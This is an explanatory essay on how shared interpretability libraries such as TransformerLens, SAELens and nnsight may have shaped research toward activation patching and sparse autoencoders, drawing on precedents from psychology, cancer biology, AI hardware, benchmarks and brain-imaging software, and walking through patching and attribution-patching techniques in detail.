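# How shared interpretability libraries shape which research questions communities pursue

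## What interpretability libraries do and what the dispute is about

Interpretability libraries are software packages for reading and changing the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Most of their users work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a trained network produces its behaviour, and most of that work now concerns language models. A few free libraries dominate, above all TransformerLens and SAELens. Two methods have developed alongside them: activation patching, which swaps internal values between two runs of a model, and sparse autoencoder analysis, which breaks internal values down into simpler parts. The dispute is over whether the libraries' design helped make these two methods the usual choice over many alternatives, and which questions became easier or harder to ask as a result.

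A library can shape a newcomer's choice of experiment from the first session. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, by the library's creator Neel Nanda, starts with a line of code that loads GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model from OpenAI. Another line runs the model on a sentence and stores its internal values. Nanda then switches off one component in the first layer, and the model's prediction error on the sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45. In the next example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should continue with "John". Nanda copies internal values from this run into a run on a sentence where John does the giving, and plots where this copying, called patching, restores the answer "John". A newcomer who changes the two sentences in the notebook's code will be running a new patching experiment.

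### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors enter the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a researcher can ask what one head or one MLP contributed.

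An activation is a vector of numbers that the network computes at some internal point, and a single sentence produces a great many of them. For one 33-token sentence in Nanda's notebook, the attention weights in the first layer alone fill twelve 33-by-33 tables, one for each head.

Software for training models rarely needs to show any of this. It needs the final error and the directions in which to adjust the weights, and it can discard most intermediate values once it has used them. To see or change those values, a researcher needs a hook, a function attached to a point inside the network that can access the activation there as the model runs. PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models, has hooks, but they act on the input or output of a whole layer, so values in the middle of a layer are hard to reach. Nanda calls PyTorch's hooks "incredibly janky". TransformerLens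 gives every activation its own hook point.

Inconsistent names also cause problems. Most open models come from Hugging Face, a public repository, where each model family has its own internal layout. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama (*nnterp*, Dumas, 2025). When an update to Hugging Face's code changed the output format of Llama and Qwen layers, many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message.

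### Two methods

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run, to see how much the output depends on it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) also call this an "interchange intervention". In *pyvene*, they run GPT-2 on "The capital of Spain is" while inserting activations from "The capital of Italy is". If inserting an activation shifts the answer towards Rome, that activation carried information about the country. Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, a small set of model components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour.

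A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. Each direction, together with its activation strength, is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent will match one recognisable concept, such as a language or a topic, whereas a single neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of SAEs in language processing and warn that a latent can have a clear meaning, or be useful for controlling a model, even if the model itself does not rely on it.

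The choice of method matters because methods can give different pictures of the same model. Wu and colleagues looked for where Pythia-6.9B, a mid-sized open model, represents the gender of a name in sentences like "Sarah walked because she". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a labelled property in activations, and it was 100% accurate at almost every location they tried. They also trained an intervention, related to patching, to change the model's pronoun, and it succeeded at far fewer locations. Someone using only the probe would have correctly concluded that the information was nearly everywhere, but might have missed that the model seems to use it in only some of those places.

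### The libraries and their users

Six tools come up repeatedly in this dispute:

- TransformerLens gives access to the activations of GPT-style models, and its current version loads more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families.
- SAELens trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that other people have already trained.
- nnsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, introduced, works on any PyTorch model and can send an experiment to shared servers if the model is too large for the researcher's own machine.
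- pyvene stores an intervention as a configuration file, which other researchers can download and run again.
- nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives matching parts of different models the same name.
- Neuronpedia is a website with a public database of model internals and, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, free tools that need no setup and no graphics processor.

Academic groups made some of these libraries. pyvene is largely a Stanford project, and Northeastern University leads nnsight. Company teams also contribute, often by supplying the original idea. After leaving Anthropic and finding no comparable public tool, Nanda modelled TransformerLens on Garcon, an internal tool at the company. In May 2025 Anthropic released its own method for tracing a model's steps as an open library, with a public interface on Neuronpedia (Anthropic, 2025). Its partner in that release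 was Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens.

Students and independent researchers have the fewest alternatives to shared libraries because they have no internal infrastructure. Nanda wrote TransformerLens partly for them and tells them that many important problems need only a small model in an online notebook.

AI agents are beginning to use the tools too. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) expects people to run Neuronpedia's new engine through their agents. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI research agent that picks its methods from a packaged library of 32 methods. A person can read about a method missing from the library, but it is less clear how often an agent would.

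### How a tool can influence research

A library can reduce the resources an experiment needs, mostly the researcher's time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B in four libraries, and each took about a third of a second, although TransformerLens took around 21 seconds to load the model, against 5 or 6 for the others. The amount of code differs more. In another of their examples, forcing three neurons to a high value so that the model outputs something like "lie" instead of "truth" takes six lines with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with nnsight. Wu and colleagues used about 20 lines of pyvene to reproduce the main result of a well-known study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts.

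Faster experiments are good in themselves, but libraries may distort the choice of research questions if they speed up some kinds of study more than others. Suppose a library cuts a patching study from two weeks of work to an afternoon, while a study of how the same behaviour emerged during training still takes two months. A student with one summer then has a good reason to choose patching, whichever method they think is better.

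Libraries also affect what people learn first. On TransformerLens's *Getting Started* page, Nanda sends readers to the main demo, then to a fuller analysis of the same John and Mary task, then to a list of open problems. The library's current front page also recommends tutorials by Callum McDougall, one of which repeats the original study of that task and teaches activation patching. Someone who follows this path will have met patching several times before choosing a research question.

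The last way libraries shape which questions get pursued is by making results easier to check. A claim about a particular latent is hard to test if the SAE is only on one laboratory's servers. With SAELens, anyone can load the same published SAE by giving two identifiers. Lin makes a similar case for the 34 standard hook points in Neuronpedia's engine, which let researchers compare the same location across models. Results in a common format are easier to repeat and build on, so they may attract more follow-up work than equally good results in private code. Even a common format can change, though. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading. The new interface leaves them unchanged by default, so anyone moving an old experiment to it has to turn on a compatibility mode to get the old numbers.

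### What would count as evidence

A default method is the method a researcher uses unless there is a specific reason to use another. Whether a method is a default is harder to measure than whether it is popular. The 138 studies in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues show that SAE research is a large literature, but a survey of SAE papers cannot show what share of all interpretability research uses SAEs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls SAEs and related techniques "central" to the field, which is evidence about their reputation. A better measure would take a defined set of papers, count the share that use each method, and check how many give a reason for the choice or try an alternative. Many papers may not try one, since *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) complains that many lack rigorous comparisons with other approaches.

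In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) coded 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in language models, recording the model, the method and 30 other variables for each. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. BERT was clearly a default in this literature, but activation patching was not, since only 19% of the work used interventional methods of any kind. The 140 papers that looked at internal mechanisms used more than 80 different methods. Defaults are specific to a community, so figures from linguists studying syntax are weak evidence about people who learned interpretability from TransformerLens tutorials.

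Graichen and colleagues also describe a method that declined for reasons unrelated to software. In 2022 Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing. The number of probing studies of BERT-like models in their database fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. The critique probably played a part, since probing's share of the literature also fell. But the total number of papers peaked in 2022 too, and researchers were moving from BERT to GPT-style models, so the critique can't explain the whole drop.

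Claims about tools have the same difficulty. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although much better open models were available. They suggest that engineering barriers may be part of the reason. That is possible, but a researcher who agrees with Nanda that small models are enough for many important problems will choose one even when a large model is just as easy to load.

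The obvious rival explanation for a rise in patching is that an admired paper made researchers want to patch and also led somebody to write software for it. In the notebook, Nanda credits the technique to earlier work by Kevin Meng and David Bau, and the John and Mary task to a study from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation. Nanda also wrote both the library and the list of open problems that newcomers receive with it. If both encourage the same kind of research, we cannot tell from a rise in patching after the library's release which one caused it.

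It would be more informative to compare researchers who have similar interests but use different libraries. If the library matters, they should choose different methods. Another useful comparison is between research done before and after a tool changes, while the research agenda stays the same. Neuronpedia reports that its circuit-tracing software once worked only on selected models and can now, with nnsight, handle any model in Hugging Face's format after a little preparation. If a series of studies on the newly supported models soon followed, that would suggest that the effort required had been holding researchers back. Researchers' own accounts of why they chose a method would also help, although people are not always good judges of what influenced them.

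There are three main views. The first is that the libraries steered research towards questions that patching and SAE analysis can answer, by making those methods easy to run, learn and repeat. The second is that the tools followed research agendas that papers, mentors and company teams had already set. The history of Neuronpedia fits this view, since *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes a site that began by collecting explanations of single neurons and then switched to serving SAE researchers. The list of research done with TransformerLens also fits, since it includes probing and studies of how models change during training as well as patching. The third view is that shared defaults were worth having wherever they came from, because a young field gains more from comparable results than it loses in variety. This is compatible with the first view.

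## Precedents for tools steering research in other fields

The claim that software steered interpretability research is a special case of an older claim that scientists' instruments help determine what they study. Scholars have made the older claim about psychology, cancer research and machine learning. They describe different mechanisms, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

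### Tools as a source of ideas

Before 1940, experimental psychologists had little interest in inferential statistics, the methods for judging whether a pattern in data could be due to chance. By 1955, more than 80% of experimental articles in leading journals used them, and journal editors soon required them. In *From Tools to Theories*, Gigerenzer (1991) argues that psychologists then turned these methods into theories of how the mind works.

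One example is research on how people detect a faint tone. For a century, psychologists had assumed that a person hears the tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold. In 1954 Tanner and Swets proposed that the mind instead works like a statistician choosing between two hypotheses, "noise only" and "noise plus signal". It sets a cut-off by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss. Experimenters then began to record both kinds of error, which had not been common practice. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed inconsistent with much of the existing data, so that data probably didn't inspire it.

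In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people work out causes by unconsciously doing an analysis of variance (ANOVA), a test that compares differences between groups with the variation within them. About 70% of experimental articles already used ANOVA. The test requires repeated observations, and researchers who followed Kelley told their subjects how often events had happened. Earlier work on causal judgement by Albert Michotte and Jean Piaget had not used such frequencies. This is Gigerenzer's best evidence that tools steer research, because a requirement of the researchers' own test appeared in the questions they asked their subjects.

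Statistics made conclusions easy to justify, since the same test would work for almost any experiment. But Gigerenzer's explanation relies more on familiarity than on ease. He argues that psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a statistician once they did statistics every day. If so, the idea should have failed before statistics became routine, and Gigerenzer finds two cases where it did. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone published a model mathematically equivalent to the later theory of signal detection, but never took the small step of describing the mind as a statistician. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik proposed an "intuitive statistician", and most of his colleagues rejected the idea.

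Gigerenzer knows of only two cases. Brunswik's imagined statistician also used correlations, the favourite method of a rival camp in psychology, so professional hostility may explain the rejection just as well as unfamiliarity does. Psychologists may also have drawn on radar engineers' work on detecting signals in noise. The argument is convincing about the form these theories took, but weaker about whether psychologists would have reached them anyway.

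Gigerenzer also thinks that psychologists inherited blind spots from the way they learned statistics. Textbooks presented one correct method and one meaning of probability, and researchers then judged their subjects by that standard. In studies of overconfidence, people who said they were 100% certain of their answers were right only about 80% of the time. When Gigerenzer and colleagues instead asked people how many of their last 50 answers were right, 80% to 90% of them no longer overestimated. Gigerenzer was a party to this dispute, but the experiment shows that a different idea of probability led to a different question and result.

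### Tools that make experiments cheap

The case closest to an interpretability library comes from cancer research. The oncogene theory holds that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, argues that so many laboratories took up the theory because it came in a standardised package with recombinant DNA techniques, which let biologists cut, join and copy pieces of DNA. Newcomers could use the theory to choose and justify which gene to study, and the techniques to study it.

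The techniques had once needed rare skill. Separating DNA by length with a centrifuge, for example, took what Fujimura calls "golden hands". Then companies began selling electrophoresis equipment, which did the same job routinely, and such experiments multiplied. By 1982 laboratories could buy a manual of recipes. They could order enzymes by post, and a non-profit collection supplied DNA probes for little more than the cost of storage and shipping. In one laboratory, a student with no sequencing experience worked out about 1,000 bases of a gene in seven months.

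The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The agency had only created the category in 1983, so some of that growth may be relabelling. But its support for genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

Fujimura interviewed researchers and watched them work, so the study includes their own accounts of why they switched. One said that oncogene research was surging because "the work is doable", but a graduate student recalled a professor's advice as "There's the funding, go for it." Virologists had another reason to move because the National Cancer Institute had broken up its virus programme after years of criticism. The interviews are good evidence that cheap techniques mattered, but they can't show how much the techniques would have mattered without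 the funding. Fujimura also leaves open whether other scientific bandwagons grew in the same way.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that some ideas in computer science win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. The main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field took decades to accept the approach. Training such a network means multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, did it well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

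Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker suspects that specialised chips now put ideas that don't suit them at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips tuned for standard networks.

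The cost differences are large, but Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks eventually succeeded, so the delay looks like a mistake. Capsule networks may have failed because they ran poorly on the available chips, or because they were not good enough for anyone to write faster code for them.

### Tools that define success

A benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed scoring method. Two groups that have never met can easily test their systems on the same images to see whose is more accurate. Well-funded institutions pay to collect the data, so others don't have to.

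Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far machine learning researchers had converged on the same datasets. They took 26,691 papers from the website Papers With Code and sorted them into 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

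Here xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is their average use. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. Suppose a task has four datasets and 40 uses. If each dataset gets 10 uses, the coefficient is 0. If one gets 28 and the others get 4 each, it is 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020. They estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses.

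This is the best measurement of concentration among these cases. The trend was weaker in language processing, the field closest to language model interpretability, and its direction there depended on the statistical model. There are also legitimate reasons for concentration, since researchers need to repeat work on a benchmark to learn whether it is good, and some data is very expensive to collect. Koch and colleagues suggest that the institutions behind popular datasets can shape the field's agenda, but say they did not test this.

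Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draw on interviews, archives and computational analysis. They argue that US government funders, frustrated by slow progress in the 1980s, pushed AI researchers towards benchmarks that rewarded only predictive accuracy. This favoured deep learning, whose accuracy kept improving with more data and computing power, over approaches with other strengths, such as being easy to explain. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch and Peterson found that several rival methods, including support vector machines, faded rapidly after about 2014, which they attribute only partly to narrow benchmarks.

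Funders may have steered research more than the benchmarks did. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA had the authority and the money to make shared tests the norm. Koch and Peterson also give large technology firms a major role, because those firms paid for the data and computing power that deep learning needed.

Benchmarks can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until it produced striking results on ImageNet, a large image benchmark. Wilson thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without a test that sceptics already trusted. A shared standard can therefore help a field accept a new method and later make it hard for the next one to be accepted.

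### Shared software and shared faults

Brain imaging is the clearest example of a fault in common software. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen across thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Researchers look for clusters of active voxels, and a software package calculates how big a cluster must be to be unlikely to occur by chance. The packages made this difficult statistical correction a routine setting.

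Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster Failure*, tested the three most common fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, divided the people into random groups and analysed the scans as if they had been recorded during a task. They repeated this about three million times with different settings. Because there was no task, a correct method should have found an effect in about 5% of analyses. When testing for clusters, the packages found an effect in up to 70%. The methods assumed that similarity between neighbouring voxels falls off with distance along a particular curve, and real brain data did not fit it. AFNI also had a bug that had gone unnoticed for 15 years.

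The highest rates came with a lenient threshold for counting a voxel as active, so the 70% figure does not apply to brain imaging in general. The paper at first cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, a number that was later withdrawn. Nichols put the number most at risk closer to 3,500. The result is still stronger evidence than any of the histories, because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. But it concerns only errors, and doesn't show whether the packages changed what neuroscientists wanted to know.

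### Objections to these accounts

Most of these histories have a survivorship problem, because people write mainly about the tools that caught on. If most well-made tools have no effect on their field, we can't predict much about a new one from a handful of successes. Hooker does mention some failures, in which several groups built chips for neural networks in the 1990s without bringing about a deep learning boom. Hooker plausibly blames high costs and a lack of shared software, which would mean that suitable hardware was not enough.

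The dataset study partly avoids this problem because it includes many little-used datasets. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were made for that task, yet in most tasks papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks at least 57.8% of the time. Making a new tool did not guarantee that people would use it. But Koch and colleagues left out any dataset that nobody else had used, so the complete failures are still missing.

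The other serious objection is that causation is reversed, because people build tools for questions they already have. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on how the reigning paradigm shapes new tools. In Hooker's own history, engineers in the 1980s built machines for LISP and Prolog when rule-based AI was already mainstream. Hooker also notes that today's chip designers favour standard neural networks because a chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and they need to be sure customers will still want it.

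Nobody designed early GPUs for neural networks, which makes them the best counterexample to the objection that researchers build tools for questions they already have. Even when researchers do build a tool for existing questions, students who arrive five years later find it ready to use and may keep asking those questions after the original reasons have gone. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes how a good hardware fit speeds up work on ideas that are practical now but can delay ideas that might be better in the long run.

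### Signs of tool influence

A growing field uses more of every method, so raw counts of papers are a poor guide. *From inference to prediction* (2026) instead compares the growth of each machine learning technique with the growth of all publications in the same area of science. With a baseline of this kind, several observations would suggest that a tool is influencing a present-day field:

- **Use of a method rises when it becomes easy.** Neural networks took off long after their invention, once researchers had GPUs. If a method spreads after an admired paper but before any convenient tool exists, the paper is the better explanation.
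- **People from different backgrounds adopt the same procedure.** Cancer researchers from several specialities used the same manuals and ordered the same materials. Funding can also cause this, so it helps to check whether the method spreads among people who received none.
- **Accidental features of the tool appear in the research.** Kelley's followers gave their subjects frequencies because ANOVA needs them. With software, the equivalent would be many studies that share a default setting or example task without giving a reason for it. If the feature was already in a famous paper, people may have copied it from there.
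- **Researchers use a tool where it fits badly.** Only 7.49% of the image generation papers that Koch and colleagues examined used datasets made for image generation. This is more telling if a better option was available at a similar cost.
- **Neglected ideas recover when they get good tools.** This is most telling if no new theory or funding arrived at the same time.
- **Errors follow the software.** If the users of one package make a mistake that users of other packages avoid, the package probably caused it. That would establish influence on results, though not on the choice of questions.

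## How TransformerLens made activation patching cheap

Mail-order enzymes and recipe manuals made gene experiments easier for cancer biologists to run. If TransformerLens influenced interpretability in a similar way, it must have made some experiments much easier than others. Activation patching is the best candidate, because the library's main functions, built-in tools and standard example all suit it.

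### Hook points and names

Nanda built TransformerLens around a small module called a HookPoint. By itself, a HookPoint passes on the value it receives unchanged, but it gives researchers a place to attach a hook. If the hook returns a different value, the rest of the model uses the new one.

In the TransformerLens demo notebook, Nanda uses a toy network to show how to replace an intermediate value. The network squares its input, adds 3, squares the result and subtracts 4, so an input of 5 becomes 25, 28, 784 and finally 780. A function attached after the second squaring can replace 784 with 0, and the network then outputs −4. In a language model the value is a large array of numbers, but the procedure is the same.

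HookPoint names follow a fixed pattern. The first layer of GPT-2 Small has 17 HookPoints. `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is a table of how much each attention head draws on each earlier token. Others hold a head's queries, keys and values, the vectors that determine which tokens it draws on and what information it copies. Replacing the 0 with a 7 gives the same kind of value seven layers later. The names also carry over between models, so Nanda can rerun an analysis on DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers, just by loading that model instead.

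Two functions use these names. `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns its logits and a dictionary of its activations. `run_with_hooks` runs the model with the researcher's functions attached at the named points, then detaches them so they don't change later runs.

Patching needs only these two operations. A patching function can use the name of its HookPoint to look up the matching activation in the stored run, so the same few lines of code work at every layer.

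The main design aim of TransformerLens, according to an older page of its documentation, is to keep the gap between an idea and its result "as small as possible" so that research can "feel like play". This aim suits experiments that run a trained model on a few sentences better than those that need weeks of training.

### The John and Mary experiment in full

Researchers call the John and Mary task indirect object identification, or IOI. The Redwood Research study *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how GPT-2 Small performs it with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Nanda's notebook contains a much smaller experiment to find where the model holds the information it needs.

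The right answer is "John" for the clean prompt, in which Mary gives away the milk, and "Mary" for the corrupted prompt, in which John does. Nanda scores the model by the logit difference D, the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary" at the last token. D is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so the model gets both right.

The code then runs the corrupted prompt again. At one layer and one token position, it overwrites the residual stream with the stored vector from the clean run, and the model computes everything after that as usual. The normalised effect of the patch is:

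effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. The denominator here is 7.014, so a patch that raised D to a hypothetical 2.5 would have an effect of (2.5 + 2.738) / 7.014, or about 0.75. Intermediate scores need careful interpretation, because a patch that only made the two names equally likely would already score 0.39.

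GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and the prompt has 17 tokens, counting a start-of-text marker that TransformerLens adds. Scanning every layer and position therefore takes 12 × 17 = 204 patched runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs. In the early layers, only the giver's name matters, as expected, since it is the only token that differs between the two prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final token, where the model uses it to predict the answer.

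A researcher can find out which heads are responsible by patching the output of each head in turn. This takes 144 runs in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, or 720 if the researcher also patches each head's query, key, value and attention pattern. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds per patch with TransformerLens on GPT-2 XL, a much larger model. At that speed, 720 patches would take about two and a half minutes.

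### Ready-made scans

Researchers don't have to write the patching loop themselves, because the *transformer_lens.patching* module documents more than a dozen functions that each run a complete scan. One of them does all 720 head patches in a single call. The researcher supplies the model, the corrupted prompt, the stored clean run and a function that scores the output, and gets back a table of scores by layer and head. These functions are the most direct evidence that the library favours patching.

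The functions also favour one form of patching, which copies a single activation at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that this direction finds components that can restore the answer by themselves. If a behaviour requires two components together, patching either one alone won't restore the answer. Patching in the other direction finds components that are necessary for the answer, but misses any that have a backup. Researchers can patch in this direction by swapping the two prompts, but they have to know that it answers a different question.

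The scoring function in the demo notebook raises an error if the answer is longer than one token. The documentation advises giving both prompts the same number of tokens, and Nanda recommends common names like Tim over names like Neel, which GPT-2 splits into two tokens. This is good advice for beginners, since split words make a circuit messier, but it makes behaviours easiest to study when they have a one-token answer and can be tested with two almost identical sentences.

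IOI fits these requirements well, and it has become more convenient over time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of IOI in GPT-2 Small, gives several reasons for choosing the task, including that a single-token answer is easy to score and that there are published circuits to compare with. The example is so standard that GPT-5 could describe the circuit's main groups of heads in a test reported by *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). GPT-5 wrongly credited the original study to Anthropic but mentioned TransformerLens tutorials.

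The task and the library also developed together. The code for Wang and colleagues' paper uses an early version of TransformerLens, then called EasyTransformer. The library may therefore have helped produce the admired study that later made the library's main example famous.

### Attribution patching

Scans require many more runs when the components are small. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and patching each one at each of 17 positions would take 626,688 runs. According to *AtP* (2024), the largest models may have billions of components to test.

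Nanda's solution, which began as a project at Anthropic, is attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the score, without running the patch:

estimated change in D = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂D/∂a

Here a is the activation, and ∂D/∂a is the gradient of D with respect to a on the corrupted prompt, which is how fast D changes as each number in a changes. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A single backward pass, the procedure normally used to compute gradients for training, gives the gradients for every activation in the model. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch.

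Exact patching takes about n × k runs for n prompts and k components, while the computation needed for attribution patching grows only with n. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives these scaling estimates and uses a more accurate variant of attribution patching for all its circuit searches. Nanda calculated a 30,000-fold reduction in computation for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda admits that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first, then individual positions only in the heads that mattered.

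The formula assumes that D changes in a straight line. If D were the square of a single activation, for example, and a patch moved that activation from 1 to 1.1, the formula would predict a change of 0.2, close to the true change of 0.21. For a patch from 1 to 3, it would predict 4, but the true change would be 8. On GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda therefore recommends using the technique to find candidates and then checking them with exact patches.

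*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a term for curvature to the estimate, which would exactly correct the error in the invented example. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so a few exact patches could remove most of it. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots.

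Attribution patching complicates the case for TransformerLens's influence. Its formula produced by far the largest saving in computing time, and any framework that computes gradients can apply it. Nanda says it is easy to code in TransformerLens, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also implemented it in nnsight with an 18-line function. If TransformerLens made patching more practical, it did so mainly by saving researchers' time.

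### What the library did to the weights

Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights in ways that suited circuit analysis. The adjustments concern layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies whenever an attention layer or MLP reads from the residual stream. For each token, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts. These steps make it harder to trace what one head passes to another.

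TransformerLens simplified layer normalisation without changing the model's predictions. The learned multiplication and shift are linear and are always followed by another linear operation, so the library merged them into the next layer's weights, which Nanda calls folding. It also centred the weights that write to the residual stream, so that their output has a mean of zero. This is harmless because normalisation would subtract the mean anyway. Only the division by the standard deviation was left, and it has its own HookPoint.

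With fewer steps in between, a researcher can more easily work out how much a head's output adds to the logit for "John". Folding also reveals a fixed bias for each token, which is otherwise hidden in GPT-2's final normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, the bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1.3 logits. This probably partly explains why D is further from zero on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. Nanda corrects for the bias by averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped.

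One drawback of folding is that the stored activations and weights no longer match those in the original Hugging Face model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also think converting the weights is the likely reason TransformerLens took much longer than other libraries to load a model.

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced in April that folding and centring would become opt-in. This change allows a test of the library's influence. Researchers whose analysis depends on folded weights will turn the option on. If many others stop folding without comment, they were probably folding only because the library did it by default.

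### Questions the interface helped with less

TransformerLens also has a class called FactoredMatrix for studying weights without running the model on any text. Nanda uses it to score how strongly each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads copies information, which takes a few seconds even though the matrices have 50,257 rows and columns. But weight analysis has no equivalent of the all-purpose patching scan, because the researcher first needs a theory of what a pattern in the weights means. Nanda calls the copying score "a bit of a hack" and tells readers who aren't following that part of the notebook to skip it.

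The library also helps somewhat with studying training, because it can load checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers saved during training. These include 600 for each of ten GPT-2-sized models from Stanford. Nanda loads five checkpoints of a two-layer model and finds that its ability to continue repeated text improves sharply between about 200 million and 500 million tokens of training. The library makes existing checkpoints easy to compare, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs checkpoints that nobody saved or who wants to test the effect of changing the training data.

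Long outputs were even harder to study. Nanda describes the library's text generation as "pretty rough" and recommends Hugging Face's tools instead. The ready-made patching functions score the logits from a single run, which works well when the answer is one name. A researcher studying why a model goes wrong halfway through a long proof would first have to find a suitable score.

HookPoints can work in any PyTorch network, but someone has to add them to the network's code. TransformerLens provides transformers with HookPoints already added. Version 3.0 also supports Mamba, which is not a transformer, but Larson calls that support rough and a proof of concept.

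Nanda also worried that patching may miss some of what a component does, because it tests the component only on a chosen set of clean and corrupted prompts. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda judges that nearly all work on transformer circuits leans towards narrow explanations of this kind, and that the field has "comparatively neglected" more general ones. The first view would predict this pattern, and the person describing it wrote the library. But Nanda's explanation is that narrow questions are much easier to answer, which would be true with any software.

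### Would plain hooks have been enough?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote the same patching experiment twice, once with plain PyTorch hooks and once with nnsight. Both programs take an activation from "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and insert it into the same sentence about the Louvre, which changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome. The PyTorch program has 25 numbered lines and the nnsight program has 19. Without blank lines, the counts are 20 and 15, and two of the five lines saved are for loading the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also built nnsight, so they had no reason to understate the saving.

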